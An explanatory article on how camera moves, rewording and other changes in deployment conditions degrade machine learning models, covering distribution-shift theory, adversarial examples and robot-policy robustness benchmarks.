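# How small changes in deployment context degrade machine learning models, and why this matters when an opponent controls the environment

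## What counts as a change of context, and how a drop is measured

Developers train a machine learning model on a large set of cases with known answers, adjusting it until its outputs match those answers. They then test it on cases kept out of training. The test score, called the model's nominal performance, predicts fairly well how the model will do in use if the conditions of use resemble those of the test. Often they differ, and a model that did well in testing can start to fail when a hospital buys another scanner or a user words a request differently. A model's deployment context is everything about the conditions of use that can vary while the task stays the same, including the sensor, the viewpoint, the site, the population, the wording, the surrounding text and the tools.

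*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how robot policies (models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements) perform when their cameras move slightly. The researchers trained policies to do five household jobs, such as wiping a table and putting a banana in a basket. With the cameras in their usual places, a policy called π0 succeeded in 63.3% of attempts. Its success rate fell to 53.3% when the researchers swung each camera 5 degrees around the robot's base, 39.3% at 10 degrees, and 16.0% at 15 degrees. The table, the cloth, the banana and the instruction stayed the same. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they had some interest in π0 doing badly, but their own policy's success rate also fell steeply, from 79.0% to 29.3%.

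Brittleness is a large drop in performance caused by a change that leaves the task and its correct answer the same. It is always specific to a model and a change, so a policy that is brittle to camera angle may perform steadily under different lighting.

### Distributions and risk

A distribution here describes which cases occur and how often. P is the distribution from which the training and test examples are drawn, and Q is the distribution of cases in deployment. A distribution shift is a difference between P and Q.

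Each case is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y the right answer. The model f produces an output f(x), and a loss function ℓ gives a number for how bad that output is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Risk is expected loss, meaning the average loss over cases drawn from the distribution:

R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is just the error rate, so an accuracy of 98% is a risk of 0.02. A test score estimates R(f; P). The people who rely on the model care about R(f; Q). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the connection as

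R(f; Q) = R(f; P) + Δ,

where Δ is the price of changing distributions. This is bookkeeping rather than a discovery, since Δ is by definition whatever makes the two sides equal. But it does make one thing plain. A hundred times as many test cases from P will shrink the sampling error in the first term about tenfold and leave Δ exactly as unknown as before. Under the 0-or-1 loss, Δ multiplied by 100 is the performance drop in percentage points.

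### What changes and what stays fixed

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule connecting input to answer, P(y | x), stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

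In label shift, the mix of answers changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Suppose a clinic's model guesses from symptoms whether a patient has influenza, and 80% of influenza patients cough, compared with 20% of other patients. When 5% of patients have influenza, a coughing patient has about a 17% chance of having it. In an epidemic, when 40% of patients have influenza, that chance rises to about 73%. The best guess for a coughing patient therefore changes from no to yes, even though the disease itself hasn't changed.

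Concept shift is a change in the rule that determines the right answer. For example, if a company lowers its limit on expense claims from $100 to $50, an $80 claim that was allowed last month now breaks the rules. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift, because the model's training data doesn't reflect the change and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the rule. Concept shift also mostly falls outside brittleness as defined above, because a model that still approves the $80 claim is out of date rather than brittle.

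Real cases do not always fit a single category. Turning the camera changes the pictures, so it is at least a covariate shift. The policy outputs movements in coordinates fixed to the robot's base, and Li and colleagues point out that converting a picture to those coordinates depends on the camera's position, which is not among the policy's inputs. If that position can be inferred from the picture, the rule from picture to movement is unchanged. If it can't, two identical pictures can require different movements, and part of the shift is a concept shift. Zhao warns against naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable.

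### Natural and adversarial shift

A robot's camera can end up 15 degrees out of place because a cleaner knocked it or because somebody turned it to make the robot fail. The pictures are the same either way, but how often they occur depends on the cause.

A natural shift is a change that nobody chose in order to make the model fail. Its distribution Q is fixed and may happen to be hard for the model, but it does not depend on the model's weak points. In an adversarial shift, an opponent chooses Q to exploit those weak points. An opponent is a person or system that gains from the model's errors and can influence its inputs or surroundings. Of all the distributions within reach, the opponent picks the one with the highest R(f; Q).

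This affects the remedy as well as the damage. Developers can respond to a natural shift by collecting examples from Q and retraining. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the same remedy works against an attacker who has to move first, because any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution that the defender can sample from. An opponent who moves second can test attacks on the retrained model and choose a new Q.

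How bad the worst reachable Q is depends on what "reachable" covers, and this is why security researchers insist on a threat model: a statement of what the opponent knows, can change and wants. For knowledge, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US standards institute NIST, distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the whole system including its training data, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send the model queries and read its answers. Gray-box attacks lie in between. White-box access is a strong assumption, and the authors defend it mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. (They call an attack on the inputs of a finished model "evasion". Tampering with the training data is "poisoning", a separate problem.)

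An opponent may want to cause one particular error or any error. Opponents also differ widely in what they can change. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirates can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate almost any change that leaves the fight watchable. A spammer has even more freedom and can write any message that delivers the advertisement.

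### What "small" means

Much of the early research on adversarial examples assumed an attacker limited to changes too slight for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need to make changes that slight, and found no compelling case. The word "small" had several meanings at once. A change can be hard for a person to see, small in measured distance, or easy for an opponent to make, and a change that is small in one of these senses can be large in another.

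Researchers usually measure the distance between two images with a norm of δ, the list of changes to each pixel. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. A person will hardly notice if a whole picture slides sideways by one pixel, but Gilmer and colleagues note that for most images this is a large change in any such norm. In the extreme case, a pattern of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the slide turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black.

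Road signs provide examples of the other two combinations. Researchers have put stickers on stop signs so that image classifiers misread them. The stickers are easy to see and took expertise to design, and the change can be called small only because it covers few pixels. Knocking the sign over changes the picture far more and is obvious to every passer-by, but it takes only a minute and no knowledge of machine learning. It also works from every angle and in any light, which the stickers may not.

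The 15-degree camera turn is small in the third sense. The two pictures differ visibly and in most of their pixels, but an accidental bump is enough to cause the change. This sense matters most when an opponent controls the surroundings, because effort limits what an opponent can do. A guarantee that holds for all changes below some ℓ2 distance does not cover the toppled sign.

### How researchers report a drop

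A drop can be measured in percentage points, as nominal performance minus performance under the changed conditions, or as a relative loss, which divides that difference by nominal performance. The two measures can rank the same systems differently. Li and colleagues propose CamVLA, a method that has the policy estimate the camera's position from the image, and they added it to π0 and to a second policy, GR00T N1.7. The last two columns below are calculated from their success rates.

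| Policy | Success at 0° | Success at 15° | Drop (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 16.0% | 47.3 | 75% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 29.3% | 49.7 | 63% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 14.7% | 50.0 | 77% |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7% | 33.0% | 47.7 | 59% |

A drop is hard to interpret without the two scores used to calculate it. Adding CamVLA to π0 slightly increased the drop in points but reduced it as a share of the starting score. π0 with CamVLA also scored higher than π0 alone at both angles, which is probably what a buyer wants to know.

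Chance can also affect the measured change, and samples are often small because robot trials are slow. In this experiment, each success rate for one job at one camera angle comes from 60 attempts. When the cameras turned by 5 degrees, π0's success rate at pushing a toy cabbage rose from 45% to 50%. That is an increase from 27 successes to 30, which could easily be luck. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a baseline policy succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at hanging headphones with a camera position that was not used in training. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 34%.

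The size of a measured drop also depends on which conditions go into the score. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a set of simulated robot tasks with seven kinds of change, including camera position, lighting, background and the robot's starting pose. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model called ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of the 10,030 changed versions, a drop of about 17 points. Its success rate was 94.92% under new lighting, 65.67% under new camera positions and 60.77% under new starting poses. The worst-group score is therefore 60.77%, a drop of about 36 points. The kinds of change differ in difficulty, so the gaps between them do not show that the model has particular trouble with starting poses. A worst-group score is also still an average over every variant in the group, so a finer division could reveal a larger drop.

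### Twenty conditions

The gap between average and worst case is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a system works under 20 conditions, all equally common. In 19 of them it is right 98% of the time, and in the remaining one 30% of the time. Its average-case performance is

(19 × 98 + 30) / 20 = 94.6%.

That is 3.4 points below the 98%, a drop many buyers would accept. But if an opponent can cause the bad condition at will, the system is right 30% of the time. Accuracy has then dropped 68 points, and the error rate has risen from 2% to 70%. Even an opponent who can force the bad condition in only half of all cases, and leaves the other half to chance, lowers accuracy to 62.3%.

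Only the shares of the 20 conditions changed between these figures, while the model and the conditions themselves stayed the same. Statisticians call this subpopulation shift. The buyer would therefore have learned very little about the system's performance against this opponent from an accurate average across all 20 conditions. A tester who tried only ten conditions, picked at random, would have missed the bad one half the time.

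Real results can be this uneven. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a robot policy that ranked fourth of fourteen overall on LIBERO-Plus and scored highest under sensor noise, at 88.1%. When only the camera position changed, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, a drop of 78.8 points.

### Confidence and calibration

Many models attach a confidence to each answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration matters because organisations often send low-confidence answers to a person, who has a fair chance of catching any errors, while high-confidence errors go through without review.

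Good calibration under P does not carry over to Q. A typical classifier computes its confidence by comparing the scores of the classes it was trained on, and Zhao points out that this comparison need not measure whether the input belongs to any of them. One score can be far higher than the rest even when the input is quite unlike the training data. In a much-cited case, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time with a stated confidence of 90%, according to Military Times.

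Averages also hide overconfidence. Suppose the system with 20 conditions reports 98% confidence in every answer. Over all cases, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 3.4 points, which looks like decent calibration. In the bad condition, the gap is 68 points, and a rule that refers every answer below 90% confidence to a person would refer none of that condition's answers.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

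Theory can show when a small change is able to cause a large drop, for instance when a model relies on a shortcut (a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not part of the task). It can't show how often those circumstances arise in a given product. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing and hold the rest still, so they can measure the drop for one model at one date, though they don't learn how common the change is in use. Experiments in which an opponent chooses the change test the worst case, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the attacker may have searched badly. Gilmer and colleagues list a series of published defences that looked strong until somebody attacked them more competently. Records from hospitals, armed forces and security teams can show whether such failures happen outside the laboratory, but several things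 have usually changed at once, which makes the cause hard to identify. Distribution-shift testing provides evidence on whether anyone would find the bad condition before it does harm. In this testing, engineers measure a model under deliberately changed conditions before use, or test live data for harmful change once the model is running.

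## Theory: why a small change can cause a large drop

Many rules can have low average error on P but give very different answers on Q. Theorists have studied which of these rules a model learns and how much its output can change when its input changes slightly.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing on pictures that didn't, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

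At least three rules solve the original task: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work on pictures from P, so no number of such pictures can show testers which rule a network has learned. A single picture of a star in the wrong corner would distinguish the shape rule from the location rule. The network's design also limits which rules it can learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned the location rule.

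Real photographs contain shortcuts because objects tend to appear in the same surroundings. Cows mostly stand on grass, and image classifiers have failed to recognise cows on beaches. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that collecting far more data does not remove these shortcuts, because the larger dataset contains the same regularities.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a photograph shows a cow, and half of the photographs do. In training, the background predicts the right answer 95% of the time. The animal's shape is the true feature, but it predicts the right answer only 80% of the time because trees and blur often obscure it.

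| Conditions | Accuracy using only the background | Accuracy using only the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 95% | 80% |
| Background unrelated to the answer | 50% | 80% |
| Opponent always sets the background wrong | 0% | 80% |

A developer who compares test scores will choose the background model. An opponent can make that a bad choice by controlling only some of the photographs. If the opponent sets the wrong background in a fraction q of cases and leaves the rest alone, the background model's overall accuracy is 95% × (1 − q), which falls below 80% once q exceeds about 16%.

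Giving the model both cues would not help. Suppose they err independently of each other. When they disagree, the background is right with probability

0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 83%.

The most accurate rule on P therefore always follows the background and scores 95%, the same as if the shape were absent. Better training on the same data can't fix this, because the model that fails is already the most accurate one possible on P.

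Data from different sites might help developers identify the unstable cue. Zhao analyses a similar model with one stable and one unstable feature. If the background agrees with the answer 95% of the time at every site where developers collect photographs, they can't tell from the data that it is the unstable cue. If it agrees 95% of the time at one site and 60% at another, while the shape agrees 80% of the time at both, developers who compare the sites can see that the background is less stable.

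### Equal test scores, different models

In the cow example, every well-trained model should fail in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate problem, in which models from the same training procedure fail differently. The paper calls a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on test data from P. Some of these models may cope well with Q, but we cannot identify them from the test score.

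One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average length of an infection, D. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the case counts determine only that difference. Suppose growth is 0.2 per day. A disease with β = 0.3 and infections lasting 10 days then produces almost the same early curve as one with β = 0.7 and infections lasting 2 days. But at the peak, the ten-day disease infects about 30% of the population at once, and the two-day disease about 4.5%. In the researchers' simulations, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of D at which fitting started.

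The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The researchers found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs and its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

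They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. Accuracy also varied more between copies on the fifth type. The test set for that camera type had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but sampling error alone was unlikely to explain the greater variation (p = 0.007).

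Some copies do better than others under the changed conditions, so testing them there can help a developer choose between them. The developer can't make that choice by training on P alone. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that minimising average training error is not enough to guarantee good performance under shift, and that developers need to add information about the task.

An opponent can exploit the differences between copies. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. Two such networks with independent random weights have indistinguishable error on P. The researchers used one network's weights to choose a small fixed change, which they added to every input. That network's error roughly tripled, while the other's barely moved. A tester who examined only the other network would have concluded that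 the change was harmless.

### Small changes that add up

When an opponent can change every part of an input slightly, a large drop doesn't require a shortcut. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why with a linear model. (An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong.) A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

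s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If each input xᵢ changes by δᵢ, the score moves by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Take 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a grey image 100 pixels wide and 100 high. Let every weight be 0.01 or −0.01, and let each pixel change by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The opponent raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Every product is then +0.0005, and the score moves by

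10,000 × 0.0005 = 5.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down. Half of the products are positive, roughly, and half are negative, so they mostly cancel. The variances of independent terms add up, which gives the total a standard deviation of

√10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05.

The opponent's changes move the score 100 times as far as random changes typically do, although each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases. The factor is n/√n = √n, where n is the number of inputs, so it would be 1,000 for a million inputs. If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, the opponent's move from −2 to 3 raises the probability from 12% to 95%. A random move of 0.05 leaves it at about 12%.

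The effect of a natural change can fall between these two cases. Suppose brighter light raises every pixel by 0.05. If 6,000 of the weights are positive and 4,000 negative, the score moves by 2,000 × 0.0005 = 1. This is twenty times the typical effect of coin tosses but a fifth of the opponent's effect.

Deep networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are nearly linear over short distances, because designers choose components that behave that way and are therefore easy to train. Near a given input, the slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel take the place of the weights. The attack moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

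δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)).

On images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, this single step made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read digits altered this much. Training on randomly perturbed digits made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. The arithmetic above suggests this is because random changes hardly ever line up with the harmful direction. Training on adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9% against the same attack.

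The linear argument only partly applies to deep networks. A linear model has the same weights everywhere, so the same change is harmful for every input. A deep network's slopes vary with the input, and a network with enough hidden units can in principle represent a function that stays flat around each training example, though training may not find one. The linear argument also concerns small changes to many input features. A 15-degree turn of a camera changes many pixels by a large amount, so this mechanism alone doesn't explain the robot policy's drop.

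Adversarial examples made for one network often work on others. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. They compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples made for the deep network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The researchers accepted that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

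This seems to conflict with D'Amour and colleagues' random-weight network, where a shift aimed at one copy left another almost unharmed. That is probably because training never changes that model's first layer, so nothing makes the two copies' first layers alike. Changing the seed gave the trained digit networks little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve of them with different seeds, and the combination still misclassified 87.9% of the adversarial examples made for one member.

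### Predictive features that people do not use

If separately trained networks share weaknesses, they may be learning something real in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the answer well in P but make no sense to people, and a slight alteration can reverse them.

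Their evidence includes an experiment in which the researchers built a training set of relabelled pictures. They altered each picture slightly so that a trained network misclassified it, then gave it the network's wrong label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. In one version, only non-robust features predicted the new labels, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains. Networks trained on these pictures still did well on unaltered ones, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). The alterations must therefore have contained information that also holds for real cats. When the researchers instead removed non-robust features from the training data, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

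On this view, training for accuracy on P teaches a model to use any cue that works, which explains both its adversarial weakness and its trouble with the cow's background. A developer can spot the grass by looking through the photographs, but would miss a pattern too faint to see.

The experiment shows that some adversarial examples use features of the data, but not that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that others are "adversarial bugs", which come from one model's particular weights and correspond to nothing in the data. The difference matters to a defender because an opponent who has no access to a model can train a substitute on similar data, and attacks that rely on shared features should also work on the target. A bug in the substitute's weights may not exist in the target, and retraining the target might remove its own bugs.

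There is also some doubt about whether people find the patterns meaningless. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses experiments in which people did much better than chance at guessing what labels a computer would give to adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a newer rival explanation, attributing the weakness to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions.

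### Errors in random noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) links adversarial examples to a more ordinary weakness, the mistakes models make when random noise corrupts their input. The 10,000-pixel image shows how the two could be connected. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel produces a copy at an ℓ2 distance of about √10,000 × 0.05 = 5 from the original.

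Suppose the model misclassifies 1% of these noisy copies and the boundary between its right and wrong answers is flat. Whether a copy crosses the boundary depends only on how far the noise moves it straight towards the boundary, and in that direction the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. For 1% of copies to cross, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.12, from the original input. The nearest error is then about 43 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

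Under these assumptions, better performance in noise gives only modest protection. If the model misclassifies one noisy copy in a million instead of one in a hundred, the boundary is 4.75 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.24. An opponent has to cover only twice the distance, even though the error rate in noise is ten thousand times lower.

This argument depends heavily on the boundary being flat. A curved boundary that surrounded the image could produce the same error rate with no error nearer than about 5. The argument also requires the errors to be spread over many images, since a 1% average could come from a few images with high error rates. The 2019 paper supports this second assumption, reporting many errors around most test images for networks trained with noise on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs.

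*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) gives a reason to distinguish adversarial errors from ordinary ones. In its experiments, errors on ordinary test inputs lay near the true boundary between the classes, where the classes are hard to tell apart, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Training with Gaussian noise reduced the adversarial errors, which suggests some connection with noise. This result contrasts with Goodfellow and colleagues' result for digits, so the benefit of noise training probably depends on the task and the kind of noise.

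### A bound on the error after a shift

These mechanisms show how a drop can arise. A bound would limit how large it can be. The best-known one, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, covers classifiers that choose between two answers. Let H be the set of classifiers that a developer is willing to consider. In the form that Zhao gives, with P and Q for the two distributions, every classifier h in H satisfies

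ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ*.

Here ε_P(h), which an ordinary test estimates, and ε_Q(h) are the classifier's error rates on P and Q. The divergence d(P, Q) compares how often two classifiers disagree:

d(P, Q) = 2 × the largest value of |P[h ≠ h′] − Q[h ≠ h′]| over all pairs h, h′ in H.

If two classifiers in H agree on every training photograph but disagree on 40% of the photographs in deployment, then ½ d(P, Q) is at least 0.4. Calculating this term requires inputs from Q but not their correct answers. The last term, λ*, is the smallest value of ε_P + ε_Q that any single classifier in H can reach. It is large when no classifier in H does well on both P and Q, as in a severe concept shift.

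To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ*. If h is wrong about a case from Q, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus the rate at which they disagree on Q. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on P plus ½ d(P, Q). On P they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

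In practice the bound is rarely tight. With an error of 2% on P, ½ d(P, Q) = 0.40 and λ* = 0.03, it limits the error on Q to 45%, but the actual error might still be 2%. The divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H, which may be unrelated to the model in use. Deep networks are so flexible that when pictures from P and Q are easy to tell apart, some pair of networks will agree on nearly all of P and disagree on nearly all of Q. Then ½ d(P, Q) is close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. Calculating λ* also requires correct answers from Q, which the developer usually lacks.

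Developers can reduce the divergence d(P, Q) by training a model whose internal representation does not show whether an input came from P or Q. But Zhao points out that if the removed information was also needed to get the right answer, λ* rises as d(P, Q) falls.

Any better bound requires assumptions about Q. Suppose deployment includes infrared pictures and training included none. Consider two possible worlds that agree on all ordinary pictures but have opposite right answers for every infrared one. The training data are the same in both, so the developer gets the same model. Each of its answers about an infrared picture is right in one world and wrong in the other, so in at least one world it gets at least half of them wrong. In practice, knowledge of the task rules out such worlds, for example the knowledge that a cow is still a cow in infrared.

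### The average and the maximum

Suppose a threat model allows a set 𝒬 of distributions, and each Q in it occurs with frequency a(Q). Average-case and worst-case risk are then

R_avg(f) = sum of a(Q) × R(f; Q) over all Q in 𝒬

R_max(f) = maximum of R(f; Q) over all Q in 𝒬.

Average error and worst-case error can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose the cow classifiers operate under training conditions 90% of the time and see an uninformative background the other 10%. The background model averages 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5% accuracy, against 80% for the shape model. If an opponent can set the background at will, the background model's worst-case error is 100% and the shape model's is 20%. A developer who minimises average error therefore picks the background model, which is more vulnerable to the opponent.

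Developers can instead train for the worst group, which is called group distributionally robust optimisation. Zhao notes that this protects only groups that appear in the training data, and that the error rates of small groups are noisy. If 𝒬 leaves out something an opponent can do, a good worst-case score is weak evidence that the model will perform well against that opponent.

A further difference is whether the opponent picks one change for all cases or a new one for each case. For a set S of allowed changes δ,

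max over δ of E[ℓ(f(x + δ), y)] ≤ E[max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)].

The left side is the risk when one δ applies to every input, such as a lamp that stays where the opponent put it. The right side is the risk when the opponent sees each input before choosing δ, and it can be much larger. Suppose a system works under 20 lighting settings, and each setting causes errors on a different 5% of cases. Average and worst-setting accuracy are then both 95%. But an opponent who can choose the setting for each case can make the system wrong every time, because every case fails under one of the settings.

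### Rewording a prompt

Language models can change their answers when a user rewords or reformats a prompt, as later experiments measure. The analysis of small changes doesn't apply directly to text, because nobody can change a word by 0.05. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, work instead with hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let p(y | h) be the probability of a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). A first-order Taylor expansion treats the model as linear near h₀:

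log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

The size of a dot product is never more than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the change in log probability is, approximately, at most

‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Liu and Chu found that this product is not close to zero. If it were, the two prompts would have to give nearly the same probability. In Llama3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the product from rising. An image classifier they trained for comparison mostly brought pictures of the same class closer together, except in its last stage. Within each family of language models, models with a higher average bound also tended to be more sensitive on an existing measure.

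This explanation is incomplete because a high upper limit allows a large change but doesn't cause one. The expansion is also accurate only when h₀ and h₁ are close, and the paper's main finding is that they move far apart. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven too. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between them to 2. The distance for the language model grew to 70, so they can't have scaled its vectors the same way, and some of that growth may reflect longer vectors.

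Liu and Chu also replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through Qwen1.5-4B. Without the replacement, the average difference in log probability was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 with the replacement a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. They take this as proof that the distance between hidden states causes the sensitivity. But copying one prompt's state into the other's computation would bring the outputs closer in almost any network, and a later copy leaves fewer layers in which they can separate again. The largest model they tested had four billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger commercial models of 2026.

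If a hidden state has n = 2,500 numbers and a rewording moves it in a random direction, the first-order change in log probability will typically be about √n = 50 times smaller than the limit. Someone who searches through many rewordings may find one that gets closer to the limit. How much closer depends on which hidden states real sentences can produce, and the bound doesn't take that into account.

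### How common large drops are

The examples above assumed that the background agreed with the answer 95% of the time and that an opponent could adjust every pixel. How often large drops occur in practice depends on these facts, so for a real product someone has to measure the rate of agreement and find out whether an opponent has that much control. Finding out which changes will hurt also takes experiments, because the definition of underspecification doesn't predict them. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers lost about 15 points on average under the strongest change in brightness and about 56 under the strongest pixelation.

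## Controlled experiments on image recognition and robot control

Controlled experiments change one condition and keep the task the same, which is easiest to do in a simulator. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, researchers reset a simulated robot to a stored moment in a task and drew the scene from two camera positions. The objects, instruction, robot pose and correct action were identical in both pictures, so only the viewpoint could explain a difference in the policy's output. Two collections of photographs usually differ in several ways at once, so a drop in a model's performance from one to the other is harder to explain.

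### Image classifiers

In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues published *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, for which they built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, although those that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. The researchers concluded that the drop came from slightly harder photographs, not from years of tuning against the old test.

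For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects at home, and deliberately varied the conditions by assigning the room, the viewpoint and the object's orientation. Some orientations were unusual, such as a chair lying on its side. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower on these photos than on ImageNet.

Two further studies searched for conditions that make image classifiers fail. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated and shifted ordinary test images. A random rotation and shift lowered accuracy somewhat, and the worst combination for each image lowered it much more. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues rendered 3D models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, in random poses. Classifiers that recognised the objects in their usual poses misclassified them in 97% of all poses. Few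 of those poses occur on a road, so this figure is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use, but it matters more if somebody can choose the pose.

These numbers are now out of date. By 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues had trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions. CLIP and an older classifier both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet, where the conditions differ, CLIP scored 72.3% and the older classifier 32.6%, a gap of about 40 points. In robot control, where the evidence is more recent, even the newest systems still show large drops.

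### Forty-two changes to a robot's task

Most current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which developers build by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it to output movements. They often test these policies on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many policies now succeed in more than 90% of LIBERO attempts, so the standard test no longer distinguishes well between them.

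*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies on eight of these tasks under 42 kinds of change. A static shift is set before the robot starts and stays the same throughout the attempt. A runtime shift happens partway through, such as just before the robot grasps the object.

| What changes | 22 static shifts | 20 runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and layout | Object moved; destination moved; destination raised or lowered; two objects swapped; path restricted; rim or opening reshaped; object resized; tighter fit | Object moved; destination moved; destination blocked; object briefly hidden; obstacle in the path; clutter rearranged |
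| Surroundings | Object replaced by another of its kind; clutter; lookalike objects; object partly hidden; object recoloured; scene recoloured; new table texture | Camera moved; camera cut off; lighting changed |
| Input to the policy | Camera position; lens or field of view; noise or blur | Frames dropped or frozen; inputs out of step; brief delay; arm and gripper out of step |
| Timing and execution | Fixed delay or different control rate | Command repeated; outdated plan replayed; brief outside control of the arm |
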